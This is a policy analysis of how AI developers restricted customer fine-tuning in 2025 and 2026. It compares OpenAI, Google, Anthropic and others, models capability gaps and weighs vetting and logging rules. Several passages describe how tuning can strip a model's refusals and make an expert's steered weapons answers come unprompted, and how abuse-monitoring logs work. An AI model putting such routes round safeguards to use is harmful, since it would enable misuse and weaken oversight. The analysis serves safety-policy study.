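In 2025 OpenAI let customers tune several models that were not its best. It offered supervised tuning for GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, and reinforcement tuning for o4-mini. The tunable version of o4-mini has the same date in its name, April 16, 2025, as the larger o3, which OpenAI did not put on its public list of tunable models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. A Future of Life Institute review that November listed GPT-5 as OpenAI's flagship and only the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini as open to tuning.

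That list never grew. Some companies tuned GPT-5 under private arrangements, as Mako did for its kernels, but customers who simply signed up could not. A customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* said that by May 2026 supervised tuning was available only for the GPT-4.1 versions and reinforcement tuning only for o4-mini. The customer complained that this left little freedom to experiment even before the service closed.

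The model that the public could tune grew older while OpenAI released newer ones. The tunable version of GPT-4.1 dates from April 14, 2025, and will be almost 21 months old when OpenAI accepts its last training job. OpenAI has already been recommending models from its GPT-6 line to customers leaving GPT-5.

### The wind-down

OpenAI told developers on May 7, 2026, that it was closing its fine-tuning service. From that day, organisations that had never run a tuning job could not start one. From July 2, OpenAI also turned away organisations that had not sent a request to a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. As the July rule is worded, a customer with an idle tuned model could have kept its access by sending that model one request in June.

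Sawers reports that OpenAI is adding no new models or features to the platform during the wind-down. Customers therefore can't use the remaining months to move their training to a newer model.

Customers could keep using the models they had already trained. A customer in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* quotes the company's email as promising to turn them off only "once the underlying base model is deprecated". In May that seemed fairly distant, because OpenAI had set no retirement date for GPT-4.1. One participant in the other forum thread expected customers to get six months' notice when it set one.

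On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. In the same schedule, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but allows three months for specialised variants and a faster timetable where safety or compliance requires one. OpenAI does not say which exception applied, and GPT-4.1 does not look like a specialised variant.

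The two January dates are eight days apart, so a customer who trains a GPT-4.1 model on the last permitted day can use it for about a week. For most purposes, the service ended on October 14, when the shutdown date became public. Customers who tuned GPT-4o as soon as they could will have had nearly 29 months of use from it, if they never needed to retrain on a newer model.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, untuned, as the replacement for all four models. It also says that in some cases developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity through its sales staff. It doesn't say whether this option covers tuned versions. Even if it does, only large customers would find it worthwhile, and the firms that gain most from tuning are small specialists.

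After January 14 a member of the public who wants to tune an OpenAI model will have to use the open-weight gpt-oss models.

### OpenAI's stated reason, and other explanations

In its email to developers, OpenAI said that models like GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats better. Sawers also quotes it as saying that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" and that it was therefore seeing fewer uses that need tuning. This is a commercial argument about demand, and neither Sawers nor the customers who quote the email report any mention of safety. OpenAI's published timetable gives no reason for ending tuning. The page begins by saying that OpenAI retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, but that sentence is about retiring models in general.

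The stated reason is probably partly true. Tuning was always hard to do well. Sawers recalls that Jeremy Howard, the Fast.ai founder who helped invent the modern method, said in October 2023, two months after OpenAI's launch, that he still did not know how to tune language models properly and had met nobody who felt they did. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, told his followers after the announcement that tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and customers. If many customers had tried tuning and found that a better prompt did as well, OpenAI would have seen demand fall.

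But OpenAI had also made tuning less attractive. By 2026 its customers could tune GPT-4.1 or o4-mini, or use GPT-5.5 untuned. A customer who chose GPT-5.5 might still have preferred a tuned version of it, but OpenAI never offered that to the public. Falling demand for tuning old models is therefore weak evidence about demand for tuning new ones.

Cost is another possible explanation, though OpenAI has not given it. One customer in the forum thread guessed that tuning might return once Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, had computing power to spare. Another thought the company wanted to save money. This makes some sense. Adapters are small, but a base model has to stay running for as long as anyone uses a tuned version of it, which ties up machines that could serve a newer model. Retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 a week after the last training jobs would free those machines quickly.

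OpenAI was also cutting other developer tools. On June 3, 2026, less than a month after the tuning notice, it announced that on November 30 it would shut down Agent Builder, its stored prompts and its dashboard for testing models. These tools have little to do with misuse, which makes it more likely that OpenAI dropped tuning as part of a general cutback, though this too is inferred from the dates.

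The closure doesn't look like a safety measure. OpenAI let existing customers keep training for eight months after the notice and announced no new vetting for them. The models were weaker than open-weight models that anyone could already download, so closing them protects very little. If OpenAI had been alarmed about misuse of GPT-4.1, it would have acted faster, as its notice policy allowed.

The earlier decision not to open GPT-5 is harder to interpret. OpenAI let a few selected companies tune its strongest models but kept unvetted customers from doing so. A developer worried about misuse would do that, but a developer short of computing power or engineers might also start with the few customers most likely to pay well. OpenAI's argument about better base models might cover this decision too, but it made that argument nine months after it released GPT-5. I think safety probably played some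 part in keeping GPT-5 closed and very little in shutting down GPT-4.1, but nothing OpenAI has published confirms either.

### Google moves to Flash models

Google has sold tuning through two services, which have since diverged. The Gemini API is the simpler one, for individual developers. The other is its cloud platform for businesses, which it called Vertex AI until April 2026 and now calls the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

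Tuning in the Gemini API ended in May 2025, when Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash-001, the last model there that supported it, and did not replace it with another tunable one. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* gives no other explanation, says Google plans to bring tuning back, and invites developers to say whether it matters to them. The notice was still up six months later. Google seems to have let the feature lapse when the model was retired, without deciding on principle that individual developers shouldn't tune. However, it left tuning available only on the platform it sells to businesses.

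The number of tunable models on that platform grew in 2025. In July, the Future of Life Institute listed only Gemini 2.0 Flash as tunable. By November it listed five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it also identified as Google's flagship. In the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, one customer wrote that a production service depended on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, that Google was due to shut the model down on June 17, 2026, and that no Gemini 3 model could yet replace it. The customer asked in particular about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

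Google later opened tuning for the Gemini 3 series, but not for the Pro model. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), supervised tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened in preview on May 20, 2026. Reinforcement tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash followed on June 15, and supervised tuning of that model a week later. On October 19 Google made supervised tuning of both models generally available and added Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It added Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, but announced no tuning for Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash.

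Google was expanding its tuning service while OpenAI was closing its own. In September Google added a console where customers can set up a reinforcement job, test their scoring function on sample prompts before paying for the training, and watch the results as the job runs. In the autumn it let customers encrypt tuned models with their own keys, reserve computing capacity for them and serve them worldwide. In May it began offering early access to a distillation service to customers who ask for it. Distillation usually means training a small model on a larger one's answers, so a customer can get some of the larger model's ability without being able to tune it.

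This is some evidence against the view that better models have ended the need for tuning, since Google sells strong models too and still found enough customers to justify the work. But the two companies' positions differ because Google runs a large cloud business. A customer that keeps its data, tuned model and software on Google's platform has more reason to stay there, so Google can gain from tuning even if few customers use it. This is an inference, since Google gives no reasons for the features in its release notes.

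They also don't explain why the Pro models are missing. One possible reason is that Gemini 3.1 Pro was still sold as a preview in November, and Google had opened each of its Gemini 3 Flash and Flash-Lite models to tuning only after the model became generally available. Price may also matter, since the customers who gain most from a tuned model often run it at high volume, where a light model is cheaper. Safety is another possible reason, but Google cannot have had a fixed rule against opening its best model to tuning, because it had done so with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

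Gemini 4 will be a better test. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on October 13, 2026, followed in November by Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Google's release notes up to November 23 describe these models' context lengths, prices and tools in some detail but don't announce tuning for any of them. It may be too early to conclude anything from this, because tuning for the Gemini 3 models came between 13 and 90 days after their release, including 79 days for the most recent, Gemini 3.8 Flash. By November 23, Argon had been out for only 41 days.

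Two details point towards more caution with Gemini 4. Google classes Gemini 4 Neon as a "Google Frontier Model" and puts it under separate terms, which it cites in connection with abuse monitoring. It also offers less restricted versions of Argon, Carbon and Neon for security work, but only to approved customers. Neither measure mentions tuning, but a company that lifts security restrictions only for approved customers may hesitate to let customers weaken a model's restrictions by training it. The pattern of the Gemini 3 series will hold if Google opens Hydrogen, which it describes as built for speed and efficiency, to tuning but not Argon.

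Gemini 3.5 Flash, a light model from 2026, scored far above GPT-4.1, the strongest of the models that OpenAI left open to supervised tuning, on Epoch AI's index. Although Google's 2026 offer is more restricted, it lets customers train a more capable model than OpenAI's open offer ever did.

### Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon

Anthropic has the shortest record of the three. In 2024 AWS began offering supervised tuning of Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock, its service for using models from several developers. The Future of Life Institute describes the model as "older and smaller" and says that safety mitigations are in place. By November 2025 Anthropic's flagship was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Claude 3 Haiku was still the newest model it had opened to tuning.

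It's unclear whether customers can still tune Claude 3 Haiku. Sawers wrote in May 2026 that managed tuning of Claude on Bedrock continued, but named no source. The institute still listed it that summer, but based this on a 2024 AWS post, which can't show that the offer was still available. Google also sells access to Anthropic's models, and it added nine Claude models between May and November 2026 without announcing tuning for any of them in its release notes.

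Anthropic gives no reason in these sources for not letting customers tune its recent Claude models. It may not want them to weaken the safeguards of its strongest models, but it is just as possible that it preferred to use its machines and engineers to run those models. Anthropic does let verified organisations use some Claude models for defensive security with fewer restrictions, though they can't train the models themselves. This suggests that Anthropic is concerned about who has a less restricted model, but it doesn't explain why customers with no interest in security can't tune a recent Claude to write in their house style.

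Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, so the tuning it offers has largely followed OpenAI's. By October 2024 it had made tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini generally available, at most two months after OpenAI did. Like Google, Microsoft has a platform to sell, and it presented tuning as one part of a service in which customers can also generate training data with a strong model, evaluate the tuned model and run it with built-in safety controls. OpenAI's timetable for ending tuning covers its own platform and doesn't mention Microsoft's, so a customer of both companies would need to check each separately.

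Amazon offers tuning on Bedrock for some of its own Nova models as well as for other developers' models. It competes with Google and Microsoft for business customers and, like them, has an interest in keeping those customers' work on its machines.

### The Future of Life Institute's snapshots

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides an outside record of these offers. Its indicator "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning" has appeared in the July 2025, November 2025 and July 2026 editions. The indicator covers both hosted tuning and released weights, so it also includes companies that don't sell hosted tuning of their own models. The latest edition uses evidence up to June 3, 2026.

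| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hosted: GPT-4o, o4-mini | Hosted: GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini | The same, closed to new customers |
| Google | Hosted: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Hosted: five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hosted: Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Anthropic | Hosted: Claude 3 Haiku | The same | The same |
| Meta | Weights of its flagship, Llama 4 Maverick | The same | Weights of Llama 4 Maverick, but not of its new flagship, Muse Spark |
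| xAI | Weights of Grok 1, an older model | The same | The same |
| DeepSeek | Weights of its flagship | The same | The same |
| Z.ai | Weights of its flagship | The same | The same |
| Alibaba | Not covered | Weights of other Qwen3 models, but not of Qwen3-Max | Weights of other Qwen models, but not of Qwen 3.5 Max |
| Mistral | Not covered | Not covered | Weights of its flagship, Large 3 |

In November 2025 Google was the only company on this list that let customers tune a closed flagship, and by June 2026 none did. The 2026 edition names Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark, Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.5 Max as the closed flagships and records no tuning offer for any of them. Customers who wanted to tune a company's best model had to choose an open one from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

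Meta made the sharpest change. In 2025 anyone could download and tune its best model, which had no tamper-resistant safeguards. By 2026 its best model was Muse Spark, which it keeps closed. Anyone can still tune the older Llama models, but a customer who built on Llama 4 Maverick cannot carry that work over to Meta's newest model. OpenAI's customers are in much the same position, except that the tuned Llama will keep working. The index records no reason for Meta's change.

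xAI's one entry for released weights is Grok 1, from 2024, and the 2026 edition lists its flagship, Grok 4.2, as closed. Mistral did the opposite and released the weights of Large 3, its flagship in the index. Its stated reason is the one it gave in reply to its failing grade, that business customers should choose their own controls. Alibaba has taken a position between the two, releasing most of its Qwen models and withholding the strongest, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss and Google with its Gemma models.

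The index is a more reliable record of what customers can get than of how safe it is. In its rationale for the indicator, the institute writes that hosted tuning "preserves core safety guardrails". Hosted tuning does leave the host's filters in place, but it often weakens the model's own refusals, as Qi and colleagues showed. The 2026 entries for Google and Anthropic report only that mitigations are in place, with no test of whether they work.

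The institute also relies mainly on what companies make public, and treats a tuning offer as closed to the public if the company has published nothing about it. Some entries need checking against the companies' own pages. For example, according to the 2026 edition, existing OpenAI customers can create training jobs until OpenAI retires the base models, but OpenAI's timetable stops all new jobs on January 6, eight days before GPT-4.1 shuts down.

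Companies don't receive a separate grade for this indicator. It is one of nine in a group on current harms, and the institute's reviewers decide how much weight to give each one. In 2026 Z.ai, which releases its best model with no protection against tuning, got a C- for the group, while Meta, which had just closed its best model, got a D-. The grades also reflect privacy, military use and past incidents, among other things, so they don't show which company handles tuning best.

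## Offering tuning only for weaker models

By mid-2026, every closed developer that still sold fine-tuning to the public excluded its best model. Customers can still train away a weaker model's refusals, but the policy limits what the model can do without them. A hospital can train the weaker model on its notes. Someone who removes the same model's refusals gets help from a system that knows less and makes more mistakes than the developer's best one, which keeps its refusals.

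The rule is also easy to apply, because the developer only has to keep a list of the models customers may tune. It doesn't have to check who its customers are or guess what a training file is for. How much protection the rule gives depends on how much weaker the listed models are than the developer's best one.

### The gap in points and months

The comparison uses Epoch AI's capability index, which draws on 41 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress. The table uses that rate to convert points to months.

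| Date | Best model open to supervised tuning | Developer's best model | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o, below 137.6 | o1, 142.7 | More than 5 | More than 4 |
| November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 137.6 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 12.4 | About 11 |
| November 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 146.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | 7.8 | About 7 |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 137.6 | GPT-5.5, about 158 | About 20 | About 17 |

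The figure for GPT-4o is a ceiling. GPT-4.1 came out later as an improved model and scored 137.6, so GPT-4o presumably scored less.

OpenAI's gap grew because it released new models without adding them to its list of tunable ones. If the best models have kept to Epoch's trend, GPT-4.1 was about 30 points, or a little over two years, behind them by November 2026. OpenAI's reinforcement tuning came closer to the frontier for a while because it covered o4-mini, the smaller counterpart to o3. If o4-mini scored a little below o3's 147.1, it was at least 3 points behind GPT-5.

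Google's best model was tunable until November 18, 2025, when it released Gemini 3 Pro, which surpassed the tunable Gemini 2.5 Pro. The size of the gap between the two is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% ranges, 143.4 to 152.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, overlap slightly.

In 2026 Google moved its tuning offer to the lighter Flash models, and the gap almost closed. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 156.3, about two points more than Gemini 3 Pro, which had been Google's best model six months earlier. *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the model card that Google DeepMind published at release, compares it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's most capable model at the time, on 13 tests. Flash was ahead on ten, including all the coding tests, and behind on academic exam questions, abstract puzzles and one of two tests with long documents. Google Cloud advertised Flash as offering "near-Pro intelligence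 at Flash-tier cost and speed".

So a customer who could tune only the "weaker" model got the better one for most office and programming work. Someone seeking to misuse the model also got the better one, at least for hacking, which depends heavily on coding and tool use. Flash was weaker at academic knowledge, which probably matters more for misuse in biology.

Release dates give a rough idea of the gap for Google's current models. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google opened to tuning in November 2026, came out 41 days before Gemini 4 Argon went on general sale. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* describes Flash as "often approaching the performance of higher-cost frontier models".

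The index probably overstates what a tuned model can do, because supervised tuning can leave some of a model's ability unused. Google Cloud's 2025 tuning guide advised customers to turn a model's reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, since the tuned model learns to answer without reasoning. Index scores for recent models usually come from runs with plenty of reasoning. Reinforcement tuning should avoid this problem, because it trains the model on attempts that include its reasoning.

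### What a delay buys

Suppose a developer opens each model to tuning a fixed time after release. If the best model's ability is $F(t)$ at time $t$ and rises by $g$ points a year, a delay of $D$ years gives customers a tunable model with ability

$$T(t) = F(t) - gD$$

If the best model gains $g = 14$ points a year and customers can tune models only after a one-year delay, the tunable model stays 14 points behind. It still reaches every level of ability that the best model has reached, one year later. The rule therefore limits how the tunable model ranks among the developer's models, but not how capable it can become.

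In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with the safeguards that its safety framework requires for "High" capability in biology, the first time it had applied them. It did so as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Under a twelve-month delay, OpenAI would have opened a model of that level to tuning in July 2026 without anyone having to show that the model had become safer or that a tuned copy of it was harmless.

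Delaying tuning by a year still helps somewhat, because companies can fix the software flaws that a new model can find, and open-weight models catch up, so a tunable closed model adds less to what attackers already have. In hacking, open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months through most of 2026, so a twelve-month delay leaves a fairly comfortable margin. A year may not be enough in biology, where nobody has published a comparable estimate of the lag and defences such as new vaccines can take longer than that to reach people.

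The delay would also leave customers little time to use a tuned model before it is retired. OpenAI is retiring the first GPT-5 after sixteen months, so a customer who had to wait twelve months to tune it would have had four months to use the result, which is hardly enough to justify the staff time spent on tuning.

### What Google found in its Flash models

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, tests models against what it calls critical capability levels, at which it says a model without mitigations "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". Below each level is an alert threshold, an early warning that leads to more testing. In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels, which prompt assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework.

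The table gives the results for two tunable Flash models and for Gemini 3.7 Flash, on which Google based its conclusion about 3.8.

| Model | How Google assessed it | Biological, chemical and similar weapons | Hacking | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | From Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, with extra hacking tests | Unlikely to reach critical level | Below critical level | Since June 2026 |
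| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Its own tests | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | None announced |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | From Gemini 3.7 Flash's results | Unlikely to reach any level | Unlikely to reach any level | Since November 2026 |

Google has used a model's lower rank as evidence of its safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on the test results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash was "less capable". This was reasonable, since a model that is worse at everything should also be worse at dangerous things. The argument was weaker for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which beat the Pro model on most of the published tests. Google then argued that Flash had no material increase in the dangerous abilities its framework covers. It ran extra hacking tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the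 alert threshold for hacking.

Gemini 3.7 Flash came closer to a critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that experts who sought the model's help with weapons did modestly better than people using the web. Some of the experts obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios Google tested. Google still placed the model below the critical level because the experts' average scores were modest and the model gave some details only when an expert explicitly steered it.

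The second reason is a poor guide to what a tuned model could do. An expert who knows how to steer the model could write example conversations in which it gives those details unprompted, and tune it on them. A novice might then get the same help from the tuned copy without knowing what to ask. So a model can be below a critical level for an ordinary user and above it after tuning. This is an inference from how supervised tuning works, and Google may have considered it.

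Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) concludes that the model has no material increase in dangerous abilities over 3.7 Flash. Google's published scores support this better for biology than for hacking. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, was flat at about 45%. On Terminal-bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, 3.8 Flash scored 90.8%, five to nine points above 3.7 Flash, depending on which of Google's figures for the older model one uses. Command-line skill is close enough to hacking skill that new hacking tests would have been useful.

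None of the three model cards mentions tuning. They describe the safeguards Google ships with the models, which Google DeepMind says it updated for 3.7 Flash. They don't report whether those safeguards or the test results hold for a tuned copy. When Google opened 3.8 Flash to tuning, Google Cloud's announcement listed the supported regions but gave no safety assessment. The documents therefore don't show whether Google tested tuned copies and found nothing worrying, or didn't test them.

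### Tuning in one field, and small models that catch up

A misuser usually needs ability in only one field, and an average over 41 benchmarks can hide a large improvement in that field. Further training can give a light model such an ability. For example, Google trained a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash for security work, called 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports a result from Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025. On Wiz's internal test of finding weaknesses, the model's recall was 7.5% to 9.7% higher than that of other leading frontier models, at less than half the cost.

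Google had reason to publish a flattering figure, and part of the lead may come from the security version's looser restrictions, since a refused task scores zero. Google's engineers also had data and machines that few customers have. Still, a model from the lighter line outscored larger ones in the field it was trained for. Google restricts that version to approved customers but lets its other cloud customers train the ordinary 3.8 Flash on their own data. Most of them would fall far short of Google's result, but Google also knows much less about the models they produce.

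Distillation from a larger "teacher" model can also narrow the gap, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a distillation service. A customer who wants to teach a model the hospital's codes can use a strong teacher freely. Someone who wants a model that gives weapons advice must first get that advice from the teacher, and a frontier model with safeguards will usually refuse. Hacking falls in between because many of the skills it needs look like ordinary programming, which the teacher will demonstrate.

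Small models also improve quickly without help from customers. The May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 139.4 on the index, according to Epoch AI, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 156.3 a year later, a rise of 17 points against 14 for the frontier. At OpenAI, GPT-5.4 mini scored 149.0, a point below the original GPT-5, although Epoch's range of 145.8 to 155.0 makes the order uncertain. GPT-5 nano, the cheapest GPT-5 model of August 2025, had already scored 138.8, slightly above GPT-4.1.

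A rule that allows tuning of only light models therefore works like a short delay. Google's Flash line passed Gemini 3 Pro's score six months after that model's release. If the next flagship has a dangerous ability that its predecessors lacked, a Flash model may well have it half a year later, and the rule would let customers tune that model.

### A ceiling set by capability

A developer could instead allow tuning of any model, including its best, as long as the model stays below a set level of dangerous ability. The table compares such a ceiling with a twelve-month delay. It uses Epoch's index as a stand-in for dangerous ability and assumes the frontier rises by 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025. The ceiling of 150 is invented, and a real one would depend on tests of weapons knowledge or hacking.

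| Date | Best model | Tunable with a twelve-month delay | Tunable under a ceiling of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 150 | 136 | Just under 150 |
| August 2026 | 164 | 150 | Just under 150 |
| August 2027 | 178 | 164 | Just under 150 |

A fixed capability ceiling is more permissive at first. As long as even the best models are harmless in the relevant sense, a rule based on rank denies specialist firms the strongest base model with no safety benefit. Later the ceiling is stricter, because it stays fixed while the delay rule lets customers tune models that exceed it.

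One weakness of the ceiling is that it depends on test results that are open to interpretation, as with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the company interpreting them wants to sell the model. Companies also set different thresholds. OpenAI put GPT-5 under its "High" biology safeguards in August 2025. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored six points higher than GPT-5 on general capability, but Google judged it unlikely to reach a critical level. Both companies may be right about their own models, since a model can be more capable in general without knowing more about biology, but outsiders can't easily check.

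Thresholds also cover only the gravest harms. A tuned model far below all of them can still write convincing fraud or deceive the customer's own users. If small models keep improving, every new model will eventually be above the ceiling. The hospital could then tune only an old model or an open one, and the developer would face commercial pressure to raise the ceiling.

For severe misuse a ceiling is still the better rule, because it is the only one of the two that depends on what the model can do. It should leave room for what tuning adds. If $A$ is the model's measured ability, $\delta$ the most that a capable customer could add by tuning and $L$ the dangerous level, the developer should open the model only when

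$$A + \delta < L$$

Estimating $\delta$ means tuning the model on dangerous material and testing it again. Until a developer has done that, it could set the ceiling for tuning at the alert threshold. Google's current offer complies with a ceiling at its critical levels but would not comply with one at the alert thresholds, since 3.7 Flash reached two of them and Google judged 3.8 Flash to be about as capable in those fields. A developer that found the stricter ceiling too restrictive could still offer tuning of models above it to customers it had checked.

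### Cost, hardware and copying

A developer might withhold tuning for its largest models for reasons unrelated to misuse. Large models need more chips for every request, so keeping one running to serve its tuned versions costs more than it does for a small model. Google charges more for tuned models, which may reflect a real cost. According to Google Cloud, customers who reserve capacity use it up faster with a tuned Gemini 3 model than with the untuned one. When Google began tuning Gemini 3 models, it ran the jobs in only two regions. These facts are consistent with a hardware shortage, but the limits applied to the Flash models, so they don't show that hardware kept Google from offering tuning for the Pro models.

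Tuning a large model may also be a less attractive product. If supervised tuning trains a model to skip its reasoning, a tuned Pro model loses some of the reasoning ability the customer is paying for, and a Flash model may do nearly as well for much less money.

Developers also worry that rivals will copy a strong model by training on its answers. Tuning could make this easier, for example by letting a rival train the model to write out reasoning that the developer normally hides. But rivals can already collect answers through ordinary requests, so refusing to tune probably adds only modest protection. Neither Google nor OpenAI has given this concern as a reason for limiting tuning to weaker models.

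The two companies' choices are better evidence of their motives than their statements are. When OpenAI opened o4-mini to tuning but not o3, it had not yet applied its "High" biology safeguards to any model, so that threshold can't explain the difference. Cost is a better explanation, since o4-mini was the smaller model, though OpenAI may also have been cautious about o3 because it knew the model was near the threshold.

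Google also offers tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind reports that 3.1 Pro did not reach any critical capability level, so Google's own thresholds gave no more reason to withhold tuning for Pro than for Flash. Cost and the Pro model's preview status are more likely explanations. Safety may have played some part, but no public document shows that it did.

A small model that reached a critical level would give better evidence of whether a developer limits tuning for safety or because of cost. A developer concerned with safety would close the model to tuning, or open it only to customers it had checked, even though it was cheap to run, while one concerned mainly with cost would keep selling tuning for it. Google has not reported a Flash model at that level, so it hasn't yet had to choose.

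## Offering tuning to vetted customers

A developer that considers a model too capable to open to everyone can still let chosen customers tune it. In the formula for added harm, $N \times q \times (h_c - h_o)$, vetting mainly lowers $q$, the share of misusers who get through. Vetting doesn't weaken the model, so the hospital could tune the developer's best one once someone had verified that it was a hospital.

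Vetting works best against the misusers whom hosted tuning would help most. A lone amateur who couldn't tune a large open model is unlikely to have a company that would pass a background check. A state hacking group could set up a convincing front company, but it can probably tune an open model itself, so letting it in by mistake often adds less harm. The exception is a closed model with an ability that no open model has yet, which would give the group good reason to set up a front company.

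### What each check stops

The table rates the usual checks against four kinds of trouble. The ratings are judgements from how each check works, not measurements.

| Check | Fake or anonymous applicant | Stolen account | Insider at an approved customer | Honest customer whose tuned model goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Stops most | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Stated purpose | Stops the careless | Misses | Misses | Misses |
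| Contract | Little effect | Misses | Deters some | Settles who is responsible |
| Limits on the data and the tuned model | Reduces the gain | Reduces the gain | Reduces the gain | Catches some faults |
| Logging and review | Catches some | Catches some | Deters and catches some | Catches some faults |
| Revocation | Ends access | Ends access | Ends access | Withdraws the model |

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes checks already in use, though for Google's security models and not for tuning. Google looks into each organisation that applies, including its security history and record of ethical operation. That should keep out a company registered last week, but Google learns little from it about the employee who logs in. Each user must therefore also sign in individually with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which typically uses a hardware key or passkey that a fake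 login page can't capture.

A customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. In *Allowlist request*, Dev_Team1 asked Google to let a project tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite while access was still restricted. The team named the project and its region, described a real-time interview tool, and said it had done all it could with prompts and had its training data ready. All of this is plausible, but a dishonest applicant could have written it just as easily. The stated purpose is more useful after approval, when the host can compare it with what the customer uploads. If a hospital opens an account to code patient notes and the account then uploads a file of attack software, the host should call the hospital.

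A contract mostly restrains organisations with something to lose, and a criminal with a front company will sign it anyway. Under Google Cloud's service terms, as they stood in July 2026, the customer alone is responsible for how it uses or changes the safety filters. The terms forbid clinical use of Google's generative AI but allow administrative tasks, which would probably include assigning codes to patients' notes. Customers have less protection when they use previews. Unless Google says otherwise, its data-processing terms don't apply to previews, customers shouldn't use them for personal data, and Google's liability is at most $25,000. So a hospital that got into a tuning preview might have had to remove every patient's identity from its notes first.

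The host can also limit what the tuned model can do. The hospital needs only diagnostic codes, so the host could restrict its model's output to entries from the official list. Anyone who stole the hospital's login could then use the model only to code notes. This wouldn't work for a law firm's drafting assistant, which has to write freely.

Limits and tests on the tuned model are also the main protection when an honest customer's model goes wrong. A background check on a school can't show that tuning has made its AI tutor less likely to refuse harmful requests. Google's terms give customers sole access to the models they tune, which, read literally, could stop Google's staff from testing those models without permission. A developer that lets customers tune its strongest model should write an explicit right to test into the contract.

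Nobody vetted the school's pupils, which leaves a further gap. Google addresses this in the Fairwind Program by limiting access to a partner's own cybersecurity, incident-response and penetration-testing teams. Partners must track which employees use the models and may not share or resell access. For customers that serve the public, Google Cloud introduced an optional label in November 2026 that attaches an anonymised identifier to each end user's requests. Google can then act against one person without cutting off the whole customer.

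Login rules matter as much as background checks. Suppose that, of the 200 misusers in the earlier worked example, 190 apply under their own names or invented ones, and the other 10 are insiders or use stolen logins. Background checks that stop 98% of the 190 would let in about 4 of them, plus all 10 of the others. Even perfect background checks would let in those 10. Login rules and usage records that stopped 6 of them would cut the total from about 14 to 8. In the case where the best open model is much weaker, each misuser adds $800,000 of expected harm, so 8 would add a little over $6 million, compared with $16 million for the 20 who got through in the original example.

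### Who reads the logs

Logging catches misuse only if software or people review the logs. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets out three arrangements, depending on the model.

| Models | What Google logs | How long | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ordinary models | Prompts, after software flags suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Google staff may read flagged prompts |
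| "Google Frontier Models", under Section 34 of the Service Specific Terms | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Software; staff may also read flagged prompts from customers on Google's standard online terms |
| Other developers' "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and several OpenAI models | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Software run by Google and the model's developer; Google staff may read flagged prompts |

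Under Section 34, Google may log prompts and responses to ensure safe use and compliance with the customer's agreement. It keeps the logs inside the customer's environment. Its software turns them into anonymised "shingles" and analyses patterns of use. Shingles are normally short, overlapping fragments of text that software can compare to find similar passages. This might help Google spot a misuser who spreads one task over many requests.

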